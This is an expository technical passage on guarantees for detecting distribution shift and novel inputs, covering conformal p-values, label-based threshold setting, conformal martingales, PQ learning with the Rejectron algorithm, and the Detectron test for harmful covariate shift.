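A threshold set on reference data satisfies premise 3, that the detector seldom flags ordinary inputs, only while those inputs keep coming from P. But the operator installed the detector to check whether inputs still come from P. A second detector could check the first one's inputs for drift, but someone would have to set its threshold on data from P too, so the same doubt would apply to it.

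### Conformal p-values

Gui and colleagues used conformal p-values to select trustworthy reports. A detector can compute the same kind of p-value by ranking a new input's novelty score among n calibration scores from P:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of calibration scores at least as high}}{1+n}$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration scores and the detector flags any input with a p-value of at most 1%. If four calibration scores are higher than the new input's score, the p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, and the detector flags the input. If twenty are higher, the p-value is 2.1% and the input passes. The detector therefore flags inputs that score above the tenth-highest calibration score. The false-alarm rate is ten in 1,000, or 1%, by the same ranking argument that gives prediction sets their coverage.

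This works for any novelty score, provided the scoring rule stays the same throughout scoring of both the calibration data and the new inputs. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that several detectors in a widely used software library break this condition, which invalidates their p-values.

The 1% false-alarm rate, like the coverage of a prediction set, is an average over calibration sets as well as inputs. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) call this marginal validity in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* and point out that it may not satisfy someone who will use a single calibration set for years. With 999 calibration scores, the true false-alarm rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% for 90% of calibration sets, and it exceeds 1% for about 46% of all sets.

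Calibration-conditional validity is a stronger property: with probability at least 1 − δ, the operator's own calibration set gives valid p-values. For a single threshold, the operator can get this by setting the threshold higher. If the detector flags only inputs that score above the fifth-highest calibration score, the true false-alarm rate is at most 1% for about 97% of calibration sets. The average rate falls to 0.5%, but the detector misses more novel inputs. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the property holds for all thresholds at once, which also makes the detector less sensitive.

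### Many inputs at once

When novel inputs are rare, most flags can be false. An operator who pays people to investigate flags may therefore prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the average proportion of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of inputs, as it did for Gui and colleagues' reports. Its usual proof requires p-values that are independent or have certain kinds of dependence. Conformal p-values aren't independent, because an unlucky calibration set distorts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues prove that their dependence is of a kind the proof allows, so the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, though again only on average over calibration sets.

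With too few calibration scores, the procedure can miss novel inputs. With 999 scores, no p-value can be below 0.1%. For a batch of 10,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the procedure flags either at least 100 inputs or none. If only 20 inputs in the batch are novel, it will almost certainly flag nothing, however strange they are.

Some other standard methods fail, including Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values in a batch to test whether the batch contains any outliers. With 999 calibration scores, the correlation between any two conformal p-values is only about 0.001, but these correlations add up over a large batch. Bates and colleagues show that when the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a Fisher's test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20%. The rate approaches 50% as the batch grows further relative to the calibration set.

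### False alarms and misses under drift

None of these guarantees limits the miss rate. A detector that gave every input a random score would have a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and a miss rate of 99%. A better score reduces misses, but data from P alone can't show by how much, because of the results proved by Fang et al. and by Garov and Chaudhuri.

Suppose the scores of ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If drift from a new scanner raises the scores of ordinary inputs by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. If ordinary inputs stay the same but a new class appears whose scores follow a bell curve with mean 1 and the same spread, the detector also flags about 9% of the new class and misses about 91%.

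The two situations require opposite responses. After the harmless drift, the operator needs to raise the threshold to 3.33 to bring false alarms back to 1%. To catch 95% of the new class, the operator would have to lower it to about −0.64, which would flag 74% of ordinary inputs. Drifted inputs and new-class inputs have the same score distribution, so the operator can't tell from the scores alone which response is right.

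Flagging drifted inputs doesn't count as a false alarm, because the false-alarm rate is defined over inputs from P and drifted inputs no longer come from P. The theorem therefore still holds. But premise 3 is there to keep the system useful, and a detector that sends every scan from a new machine to a doctor is no longer useful. Feng and colleagues' monitor likewise detected a real change in the inputs when it flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

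### Reweighting the calibration scores

If the operator knows how ordinary inputs have drifted, weights can correct the p-values. Let w(x) be the density ratio of ordinary inputs now to ordinary inputs under P. For a new input x with score s, the weighted p-value is

$$p=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,s_i\ge s}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

In *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2023) use a version of this formula that breaks ties at random. They developed it mainly to select promising cases, such as drug candidates, and extended it to detect outliers when ordinary inputs have shifted.

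Suppose 100 of the 999 calibration scans show infants, but half the patients at a new clinic are infants. Infants are five times as common at the clinic, so their scans get a weight of 5, and adult scans get a weight of 5/9. Suppose also that ordinary infant scans tend to look unusual, and the ten highest calibration scores all belong to infants. The unweighted detector then flags about 10% of ordinary infant scans, and so about 5% of all ordinary scans at the new clinic. If nine calibration scores are higher than an infant scan's score, its unweighted p-value is 1%, and the detector flags it. Its weighted p-value is 50/1,004, or about 5%, so the scan passes when weights are used.

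The correction works only where the calibration data overlap with the new inputs. If the calibration set contained no infants, no weighting could estimate how ordinary infant scans score. Even with five infants among the 999 scans, each infant scan would get a weight of about 100, and the lowest possible p-value for a new infant scan would be 100/1,100, or 9%. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold at a 1% threshold, but the detector would accept every scan from infants, who make up half the patients, including scans showing a disease the classifier had never seen.

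The weights also have to describe ordinary inputs only, but an operator who estimates them from everything that arrives will include the novel inputs. If a new disease makes some kind of scan more common, the estimated weight for that kind of scan rises, its p-values rise with it, and the detector becomes less likely to flag the disease. Jin and Candès avoid this by specifying which features may change. In the example, the mix of ages may differ, but scans of patients of a given age should look as they did before. This is sensible if the operator knows that only the mix of ages changed, but the calibration data can't confirm that.

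When many inputs are tested, weighting can also destroy the kind of dependence among the p-values that the Benjamini–Hochberg proof requires. Jin and Candès therefore designed a replacement procedure that controls the false discovery rate with weighted p-values.

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) uses e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for an ordinary input, so a large one is evidence of novelty. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values works however the e-values depend on one another. One application is finding malicious prompts to a language model, with harmless prompts as the reference data. Because labelled prompts are expensive, the method uses all the reference data both to train the score and to calibrate it, where the standard method splits the data in two. Lee and colleagues also extend the method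 to harmless prompts whose distribution has changed, but they assume that the change is known. That is realistic if, say, a company has just doubled its share of customers in one country and nothing else is different, but much less so if what people ask about changes gradually.

### Comparing like with like

Another option is to compare each input only with similar ones. In bicycle rental data, 500 rentals might be ordinary at 8 a.m. and very strange at 3 a.m. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, split each input into a context X (here the hour) and a quantity W (the number of rentals), and test whether W is unusual given X. Their method first estimates how each score ranks among scores from similar contexts. It then ranks the new input's local rank among those of the calibration inputs, and this second ranking makes the p-value valid.

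The rental data was tested with artificial anomalies added and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The localized method found 57% of the anomalies, while ordinary conformal p-values found 26%. Both kept the false discovery rate below the target.

The theorem assumes that contexts have the same distribution as before, so its guarantee doesn't cover a change in how often each hour occurs, even if the detector compares like with like. Wu and colleagues tested changes in the context distribution only in simulations. A shifted average or a wider spread did no harm, but a narrower spread tended to push the false discovery rate up to around the target or slightly above it.

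### Setting the threshold with human labels

The operator can also pay for labels while the system is in use. Labels make it possible to estimate the miss rate, which no amount of calibration data from P allows. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, adjust the detector's threshold in this way. (They count familiar inputs as positives, so their "false positives" are misses.)

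1. At first the detector flags everything, and a human expert records whether each input is novel.
2. Once the detector starts accepting inputs, the expert still labels every flagged input, plus a random 20% of the accepted ones.
3. Each miss found in the random sample counts as five. If the expert has found 190 novel inputs among the flagged ones and two in the sample, the estimate is ten misses out of 200 novel inputs, or 5%.
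4. The system adds a margin for sampling error and chooses the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping the estimated miss rate plus the margin below a limit, such as 5%.

The margin has to hold at every moment and for every threshold, because the system keeps checking and adjusting. It also has to account for how earlier thresholds influence which inputs the expert labels.

The main drawback is the wait before the detector may accept any input. In simulations with a 5% limit, this took an average of 14,167 inputs when 2.5% of inputs were novel and 1,770 when 20% were, or about 354 novel inputs in both cases. If one input in 1,000 were novel, the expert would have to review roughly 354,000 inputs first. The simulations used a margin whose constants were tuned by experiment. With the same settings, the margin in the proof would require at least 8,000 novel inputs, over twenty times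 as many.

The guarantee assumes that the distribution of novel inputs stays the same. Ordinary inputs can drift, and novel ones can become more or less frequent, without changing the miss rate at a given threshold. Drift in ordinary inputs takes up the expert's time but doesn't cause misses. So this method tolerates drift in ordinary inputs, which breaks a conformal false-alarm guarantee, but not the arrival of a new kind of novel input. Vishwakarma and colleagues reduce the damage from such a change by estimating the miss rate from only the most recent novel inputs. With a shorter window, the estimate reflects the change sooner but has a larger margin of error, which creates more work for the expert.

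*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) also retrains the novelty score itself on the novel inputs that the expert finds. This helps with the problem Li and colleagues identified of not knowing in advance which features to use. In some tests that started from the energy score, the share of ordinary inputs accepted ended up over 40% higher than with a fixed score, with misses still below 5%.

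Retraining makes the proof harder because a score looks better than it is on the novel inputs it was trained on. The proven version of ASAT therefore estimates misses only from inputs that arrived after the latest retraining. The experiments used a simpler version that reuses all the data, so they don't test the theorem directly. When the novel images changed from easy ones, such as digits and textures, to ones resembling the familiar classes, the miss rate temporarily exceeded 5%. In another test with a sudden change, the excess was initially larger than with a fixed score because the retrained score had specialised in the earlier kind of novelty. Yamada and colleagues also assume that the expert never makes a mistake.

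### Checking the classifier's errors directly

Labels can also show whether the classifier is wrong, which matters more for premise 2 than whether an input is novel. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled sample from the new population. Part of the sample is used to train an "audit model" that predicts whether the old classifier will be right on a given input, and the rest is used to calibrate new prediction sets. With two possible labels, the audit model can correct the classifier. For example, if the classifier predicts "tumour" and the audit model gives that prediction a 30% chance of being right, the combined system assigns a 70% probability to "no tumour".

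The new sets have guaranteed average coverage in the new population, whatever the shift was, because the calibration data now come from that population. Coverage on the inputs that the old classifier handles badly depends on the quality of the audit model. Suppose these inputs make up 10% of the total, the coverage target is 90%, and the audit model puts 2% of all inputs in the wrong group. The theorem for the version of the method designed to protect such groups then guarantees only 68% coverage on the badly handled inputs.

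The results were better than this worst case. The experiment used tissue images from CAMELYON17, 10% of them from a new hospital, and between 200 and 2,000 labels. Standard recalibration reached 90% coverage overall but fell below that on the unreliable images. The audited sets had higher coverage on those images without being much larger. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a good audit model is hard to train from very few labels. They also haven't yet extended the method to a population that keeps changing, so the operator would need a new labelled sample after another shift.

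*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that buys labels continuously for a population that keeps changing. The system draws a random sample from the most recent inputs, has it labelled, and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate that remains valid however often the system checks it. The classifier continues as long as the bound is below a limit. Otherwise, the system abstains and hands over, then goes back to an earlier model or retrains. It also monitors unlabelled signs of drift, such as changes in the classifier's features and confidence, but only to decide how many labels to buy and which repair to try. A mistaken drift signal can waste money or delay a repair, but it can't invalidate the bound, because the bound's validity depends only on random sampling.

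On a stream of CAMELYON17 images from a sequence of hospitals, with an error limit of 20%, a system that only raised alarms had 46 safety violations, and one that abstained when the classifier was uncertain had 14. The full controller had none, but it had seven when the error bound was removed. Running the full controller took about eight times as much computation as the alarms alone, but less than half as much as adapting the model continuously.

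By Langford's formula, about 15 labeled inputs are enough to certify a 20% error limit in a single check at 95% confidence, if the classifier gets them all right. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000, and the operator has to label a new sample whenever the recent inputs change. The bound also applies only to the average error rate over the recent inputs. If a new disease makes up 1% of them and the classifier gets every case wrong, the error rate rises by at most one percentage point, which can easily fit within a 20% limit.

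### Monitoring the whole stream

A conformal test martingale accumulates evidence over a stream of inputs and raises an alarm when the distribution seems to have changed. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets, at fair odds, that the next p-value will be small. While the inputs are exchangeable, no betting strategy makes money on average. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the power martingale, which multiplies the gambler's money after each input by

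$$\varepsilon\,p^{\varepsilon-1}$$

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 1% multiplies the money by 5, one of 25% leaves it unchanged, and one of 100% halves it. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches λ is at most 1/λ, so an alarm set at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the stream. By comparison, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary inputs gives about 100 false alarms for every 10,000 of them.

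The bound requires each p-value to be valid given everything that came before, and reusing a single calibration set doesn't ensure this. If the set happens to make p-values slightly too small, the gambler can profit from that error indefinitely. The standard construction avoids this by adding each new input to the comparison set and breaking ties at random.

How long the alarm takes depends on the size of the change and when it happens. These estimates assume p-values that are accurate for the original distribution. If the scores of all inputs rise by one standard deviation at the start, the gambler's money typically grows by about 53% per input and reaches 100 units after about 11 inputs. During normal operation, the money typically shrinks by about 18% per input. After 1,000 ordinary inputs, almost none is left, and the same change would then take about 470 inputs to trigger the alarm.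 Hennhöfer and colleagues' software includes a version that keeps restarting the bet, which makes it more sensitive to late changes.

Rare novel inputs are much harder to detect. Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and each of them outscores all 999 calibration examples. With ε = 0.5 the money still shrinks, because the gains on novel inputs don't cover the losses on ordinary ones. This happens whenever fewer than about 6.5% of inputs are novel. With the best value for this case, ε ≈ 0.94, the money would reach 100 units after roughly 2,700 inputs, about 27 of them novel, but nobody would know that value beforehand. Mixing several values of ε reduces this problem. A martingale is suited to detecting that a hospital has replaced its scanner, but not to stopping a single dangerous input. An alarm also doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

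### What ends the regress

Every method in this section avoids an endless series of detectors by relying on something other than data from P.

| Method | What ends the regress | What it can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted p-values | An assumption: a known density ratio and shared support | Few false alarms after ordinary inputs drift |
| Localized p-values | An assumption: contexts are distributed as before | Few false discoveries, judged in context |
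| Adaptive thresholds and ASAT | Labels, and an assumption that novelty stays the same | Few misses |
| Audited conformal prediction | Labels from each new population | Average coverage in that population |
| Drift-to-action controllers | Labels from recent inputs, for as long as the system runs | A limit on the recent average error rate |
| Conformal test martingales | Time, while evidence accumulates | Few false alarms over the whole stream |

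Labels give the strongest guarantees, since they can reveal misses and errors that novelty scores can't. But an operator who can get labels for a large enough random sample from deployment can use them to bound the error rate there, as Lamaakal and colleagues do, whether or not a detector is running. The guarantee then comes from the labels, though the detector may still prevent many errors and save the experts a lot of work.

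## Guarantees for arbitrary test inputs using unlabelled data

Labels from deployment are hard to obtain, but the system receives unlabelled inputs anyway. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved that a batch of these inputs, labelled data from P and the option to abstain are enough to limit errors on any distribution Q. Their theorem assumes that the correct answers follow a rule from a known class of finite VC dimension, but it assumes nothing about where novel inputs can occur.

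### The repeated-error adversary

An adversary who finds one input that a system accepts and gets wrong can send it repeatedly, however accurate the system is on P. Training a better detector in advance doesn't solve this, because the adversary needs only one mistake that gets past it. That input may look ordinary, and every copy looks the same, so the attack can be detected only by examining many inputs together.

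The same thing can happen without an adversary. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that then receives scans of COVID-19 patients. Each scan might look familiar on its own, but a dense cluster of similar scans is suspicious. Their other example is spammers who disguise explicit images to evade a filter, sometimes with changes as conspicuous as a large coloured rectangle. Much of the research on adversarial inputs considers only changes too small for a person to notice, so it doesn't cover conspicuous ones like these.

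An abstention rule fixed in advance is therefore safe only if it never accepts a mistake. Otherwise, the system has to choose the rule after receiving the test inputs.

### What PQ learning guarantees

In PQ learning, the learner receives n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q, and returns a classifier with a rule for when to abstain. For every P, every Q and every correct rule in the class, it must achieve

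$$\Pr\big[\,\text{abstention rate on }P+\text{error rate on }Q\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

The error rate here is the share of all inputs from Q that the system answers wrongly, not the selective risk.

PQ learning limits abstention on P, even though the system's inputs come from Q, because no algorithm can promise a low abstention rate on Q. If everything in Q is unlike the training data, the right response may be to abstain on all of it. Limiting abstention on P still rules out the trivial solution of never answering, and it is what premise 3 requires. It is also why the impossibility result in *Certify or Refuse* does not apply to PQ learning, since that result concerns the minimum share of inputs from Q that are answered.

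The abstention rate on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most the total variation distance between them, which is the share of inputs one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. This bound can be very loose. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on 100 equally common species of mushroom and used where only ten species grow, nine of them familiar. The total variation distance is 0.91, but abstaining on the new species alone would affect only 10% of inputs. A second bound is tighter in such cases. If no familiar species is more than ten times as common as in training, an abstention rate of 0.1% on P leads to unnecessary abstention on at most 1% of inputs from Q.

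### How Rejectron works

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data equally well but give different answers on the test inputs.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples. In the basic setting, h gets all of them right.
2. Start by accepting every test input.
3. Search the class for the classifier c with the highest score, where

$$s(c)=\text{share of test inputs accepted so far with }c\ne h\;-\;(n+1)\times\text{share of training examples with }c\ne h$$

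4. If the score is above ε, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and go back to step 3.
5. If not, stop. The system answers with h wherever h and all the chosen classifiers agree, and abstains everywhere else.

Because of the weight n + 1, a single disagreement on the training data lowers the objective by more than disagreement on the whole test batch can raise it. So every classifier that Rejectron selects fits the training data perfectly.

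The user can find the best c in step 3 by running an ordinary training algorithm that minimises errors on an artificial dataset. The dataset contains n + 1 copies of each training example and one copy of each accepted test input, which is labelled with the opposite of h's answer. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

For example, suppose each input is a number between 0 and 100, and the correct label is positive inside one unknown interval and negative elsewhere. All 1,000 training examples are negative, so h always answers "negative". Of the 1,000 test inputs, 300 lie between 41.2 and 41.3, where there are no training examples. With ε set to 5%, Rejectron finds the classifier that answers "positive" only in this gap. This classifier disagrees with h on 30% of the test inputs, so Rejectron abstains in the gap. If the best remaining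 classifier disagrees with h on only 12 test inputs, or 1.2%, Rejectron stops because this is below ε.

The 300 inputs may all be negative, in which case h was right. But the labelled data can't show whether they are, and being wrong would affect 30% of the batch. Rejectron comes much closer to premise 2 than a novelty score does, because it looks for inputs whose labels are in doubt. It also never abstains on a training input, whereas a cap on the density ratio could reject a familiar input just because it had become more common.

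Rejectron is also less cautious than a KWIK learner, which abstains whenever any two plausible hypotheses disagree. In the interval example, a tiny positive interval could surround any number not in the training data, so a KWIK learner would abstain on nearly everything. Kalai and Kanade note that this can happen even when P and Q are the same.

### Why the guarantee holds

The correct rule f is in the class and fits all the training data, so it is always one of the candidates in step 3. Its score is the share of test inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. If that share were above ε, Rejectron could have chosen f and would not have stopped, so the error rate on the batch is at most ε. This half of the proof doesn't use probability, so it applies to any batch, including one from an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm. In the interval example, the true positive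 interval can contain at most 12 of the accepted test inputs.

The other half shows that Rejectron answers most ordinary inputs. The training set and a fresh set of equal size can be formed by drawing 2n inputs from P and splitting them randomly in half. If any one possible abstention region contains s of these inputs, Rejectron can end up with it only if all s fall in the fresh set, since Rejectron never abstains on a training input. The chance of that is at most $2^{-s}$, which is below one in a million for s = 20.

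Rejectron chooses its region after seeing the data, so the proof has to allow for every region it might choose. A class with VC dimension d can label 2n inputs in at most about $(2n)^d$ ways. A region depends on h and up to T other classifiers, which gives at most $(2n)^{d(T+1)}$ possibilities. Multiplying this number by $2^{-rn}$ bounds the chance that Rejectron abstains on more than a share r of the fresh inputs. Setting the product equal to δ, and using the fact that T is at most 1/ε, gives

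$$r\le\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2 2n+\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

A stricter error limit allows more rounds, which allow more complicated abstention regions that may cover more of P. With 95% confidence, a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples of each kind, limiting errors in the batch to 10% gives a bound of 3.5% on abstention among ordinary inputs. Limiting errors to 1% raises that bound to 35%. The error limit and the abstention bound are equal at about 5.9%.

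This bound holds even if an adversary replaces some inputs in a fresh batch. The unreplaced inputs on which the system abstains still make up at most a fraction r of the whole batch.

### How much data the guarantee requires

For future inputs from Q, the error bound also has to allow for the chance that the batch was unrepresentative. Theorem 5.2 in the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε\* and the abstention rate on P is at most ε\*, where

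$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

With the same numbers as before, the theorem allows an error rate of 19.9% on Q and an abstention rate of 9.9% on P. Lowering the error bound to 1% takes about 60 million labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones. A VC dimension of 10 is also tiny, the same as for a linear classifier with nine features. For a modern neural network, the formula would give no useful bound at any realistic sample size.

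Part of this weakness is unavoidable. When P and Q are the same, the error bound for a classifier that fits its training data shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n, so doubling the data about halves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can have a bound that shrinks faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the worst case, so halving the bound takes four times as much data.

The proof uses a situation like this one, where P is uniform over 800,000 inputs and Q is uniform over 2,828 of them. Ten of those 2,828 are positive, and every other input is negative. After 100,000 training examples, the learner has not seen about 88% of the 2,828. It can abstain on the unseen ones, which means abstaining on about 0.31% of P, or answer "negative" on them and get about 0.31% of Q wrong. No strategy makes the sum of the abstention rate on P and the error rate on Q much smaller than 0.3%. Extra unlabelled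 inputs don't help, because this holds even if the learner knows Q exactly.

This 0.3% is far below the roughly 30% that the theorem allows for the two rates combined. A better analysis or algorithm might narrow the gap, but could not remove the square root.

### When no rule in the class is perfect

The bounds so far assume that some rule in the class is always right. If the best rule errs on a fraction η of each distribution, no learner can guarantee that its error rate on Q plus its abstention rate on P is less than $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. At η = 2% this limit is 5%, however much data the learner has.

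This is because a rule can be wrong on inputs that are rare under P but common under Q. Suppose ten rare inputs each make up 1% of P, and all have negative labels in training. Under Q, these ten are the only inputs, and one of them is now positive. A rule that answers "positive" for that input alone errs on 1% of P and never on Q. But the learner can't tell from the training data which input it is, so it must either abstain on all ten, which make up 10% of P, or answer "negative" and get 10% of Q wrong.

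Rejectron comes within a constant factor of the limit if the user knows η, but the constants are large. With η = 1%, the theorem allows an error rate of up to 30% and an abstention rate of up to 57%, even with unlimited data. Random mistakes in the labels are less serious. If each label is wrong independently with probability below one half, the user can train a preliminary classifier on a much larger extra sample, use it to correct the labels, and then run Rejectron as usual, but the size of the extra sample has to grow with the square of n.

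### Rules that don't change, and inputs that arrive together

The theorem requires the correct label of each input to stay the same between training and use. This is reasonable for recognising a letter, but not for deciding whether an image is illegal if the law changes. Unlabelled data could not reveal such a change.

The requirement that the correct rule belong to the class of rules considered also excludes some new kinds of object. A dog has no correct label among "airplane", "cat" and "truck". If the task is instead to say whether an image shows a cat, the correct answer for a dog is "no", but no rule in the class can tell dogs from cats if the rules use only features that are the same for both.

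The user also needs a batch of test inputs before choosing the abstention rule. An operator who classifies files overnight already has such a batch. A content filter that must answer immediately could rerun the algorithm each day and flag suspicious images afterwards, but for a self-driving car, the next day would be too late. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee for an adversarial batch doesn't cover someone who sends inputs one at a time and receives each answer immediately.

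Even when the assumptions hold, they warn against using PQ learning as a substitute for representative data. If a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces abstained more often on dark-skinned ones, it might make fewer errors but would still treat people unequally.

### URejectron and the handwritten letters

A second algorithm, URejectron, doesn't use the training labels to choose where to abstain. In each round, it looks for two classifiers that agree with each other on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs, and abstains where they disagree. This lets it work with any number of classes and any separately trained classifier that fits the training data. But it requires a more powerful search, and it may abstain on inputs whose labels the training data would have determined.

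Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight handwritten lower-case letters, with 56,000 training images. In a single round, they trained one model to distinguish reference images from test images and abstained on any image it judged likely to be a test image. They used two test sets, each half ordinary lower-case letters. The other half was capitals in one set and, in the second, near-copies of one misclassified image per letter, each differing from the original in one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256. In both cases, a suitable threshold gave low error on the test set and little abstention on P, though the paper gives these results only as curves.

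They compared this with SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain from reference data alone. On the mixture of lower-case and capital letters, it handled the natural change well, abstaining on 45.9% of images, mostly capitals, and getting only 0.8% of its answers wrong. On the test set with repeated mistakes, its reported error rate was 76.8%. This figure presumably covers only the repeated mistakes, because the system answered most of the ordinary images correctly and they made up half the set. SelectiveNet couldn't use the repetition as a reason to abstain, because it processed each image separately.

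The experiment is a demonstration rather than a realistic test, because the adversary sent thousands of nearly identical images, which are easy to recognise as a group. An attacker who had many different images that the model misclassifies could send fewer near-copies of each, which would probably make them harder to detect.

### A fixed price for abstaining

Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root by giving each abstention a fixed cost α, as Chow did, and minimising the total cost on the test batch. For any choice of abstentions, each classifier that fits the training data implies a total cost if that classifier is correct. Their algorithm chooses the abstentions that make the highest of these costs as low as possible. It can do this without knowing the test labels or the underlying distributions.

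The proof compares this choice with that of someone who knows which inputs an adversary replaced. That person could abstain on just those and answer the rest, which come from P and on which classifiers that fit the training data rarely disagree. Since the algorithm minimises the worst-case cost, its own worst case is no higher. For covariate shift, the expected cost is at most

$$\alpha\,\lVert P-Q\rVert_{\mathrm{TV}}+\frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

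where the first factor after α is the total variation distance. With a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples, the second term is only about 0.36%. It falls to 1% with about 33,000 examples, where Rejectron's error bound needed 60 million.

These guarantees aren't equivalent, however. Suppose a region makes up 1% of P and nearly all of Q, and the training data leave some of its labels in doubt. If a PQ learner abstains there, that 1% counts against its allowance for abstaining on P. With a fixed penalty, the learner loses α each time it abstains on an input from Q, but the first term of the bound already allows for nearly that much. If P and Q don't overlap, the bound is slightly above α, which is no better than always abstaining. The user also has to set the penalty, which Geifman and El-Yaniv wanted to avoid.

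The covariate-shift bound applies only to the average over batches. If half of Q lies in a region with no training data, the number of inputs from that region varies by chance, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. Kalai and Kanade prove that, for any algorithm, the loss exceeds the first term by at least about α/√n in a constant fraction of cases. An operator who needs a guarantee for a single batch must allow for this excess.

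### Faster algorithms and tests of the whole batch

Both methods rely on finding the classifier with the fewest errors on an arbitrary dataset, which can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) reports that PQ learning for every possible P is as hard as another problem that computer scientists believe takes time exponential in √d for linear classifiers with d features.

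Researchers have found faster algorithms by assuming that P has a convenient form, such as a multidimensional bell curve. Under this assumption, a learner needs no test inputs to learn a linear classifier whose boundary passes through the centre of the curve. Training examples determine the direction of the boundary to within a small angle, and the system can abstain on every input that two boundaries within that angle would classify differently. It then rarely abstains on inputs from P, and with high probability it makes no mistakes on the inputs it does classify, which leaves the repeated-error adversary without an error to exploit.

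For general linear classifiers, the training data may all have the same label and contain almost no information about the boundary. Goel and colleagues therefore remove suspicious test inputs. Suppose there is one feature and P is the standard bell curve, so the average square of an input is 1. If the test inputs have an average square of 500, then beyond some distance from the centre there must be far more of them than P would produce. The algorithm abstains on inputs beyond that distance and checks the rest again. With many features, it examines low-degree polynomials of the features instead of single numbers.

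When it stops, the average square of every such polynomial on the accepted inputs is at most a fixed multiple of its average square under P. This bound works like the cap L on the density ratio, but it constrains only certain averages, which can be estimated from a sample. It is enough to bound errors for classes of rules that such polynomials approximate well, including small decision trees and combinations of several linear rules.

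The running time of these algorithms doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features, but many are still impractical. If even the best linear classifier may make errors, the running time grows like the number of features raised to a power of about 1/ε⁴, which is around 10,000 at ε = 10%.

Testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows the system to refuse the whole test distribution. If the system accepts, its classifier must be accurate on that distribution, and it must accept when there is no shift. The first algorithms compared averages of products of features under P and Q. They were fast, but a few extreme values can change such an average, so the algorithms could refuse because of a shift much smaller than the permitted error rate. The tolerant algorithms of Goel and colleagues use outlier removal to accept distributions whose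 total variation distance from P is up to a constant times the permitted error rate. This matters because even two samples from one hospital never match exactly. A system that refuses a whole batch also abstains on inputs it could have handled, whereas a PQ learner can abstain on only some of the inputs.

### Testing whether a shift is harmful

Many operators only want to know whether their current classifier still works, and novelty scores alone can't show this. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) adapts Rejectron into a test called the Detectron.

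One way to detect a harmful shift is to train new classifiers to agree with the original on its training data but disagree with it on a small batch of new, unlabelled inputs. This should be hard if the original classifier's training determines the answers on those inputs. For comparison, the method trains a second group of classifiers in the same way to disagree with the original on fresh inputs from the training distribution P. Much more disagreement on the new batch than on the inputs from P is evidence of a harmful shift.

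Ginsberg and colleagues had to change several parts of Rejectron to make this practical. The original algorithm handles only two classes, does nothing to prevent overfitting, and copies each training example about n times, which would turn 100,000 examples into ten billion. Instead of copying examples, they gave each new input a weight small enough that disagreeing on all the new inputs is worth less than getting one more training example right. For problems with many classes, they rewarded a classifier for spreading its probability over every label except the original one.

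In tests on image and tabular data, the Detectron detected harmful shifts better than existing methods, especially with as few as ten new inputs. An older method, which compares the classifier's output probabilities before and after a shift, needed about 200 inputs to identify shifts confidently.

The theorem covers a version of the test that trains the new classifiers on some of the inputs and measures disagreement on the others. With only ten inputs, this split leaves too few for measuring disagreement, so the practical version uses the same inputs for both. The result also depends on the networks being flexible enough to disagree. If every network that fits the training data makes the same mistake on a new disease, the test won't detect that mistake.

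### Learning when to stop acting

These methods and Taylor's rule for a series of inputs all assume that the system's answers don't affect which inputs come next. This is false for a robot or a car, where one bad action can lead to a state that the training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends Rejectron to this case.

The learner receives an expert's situations and actions from a training environment. From the test environment, where the same action may have different consequences, it receives only the situations the expert reached, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands. It must return a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a rule for stopping. The system should rarely stop in the training environment, and in the test environment it should perform about as well as the expert until it stops.

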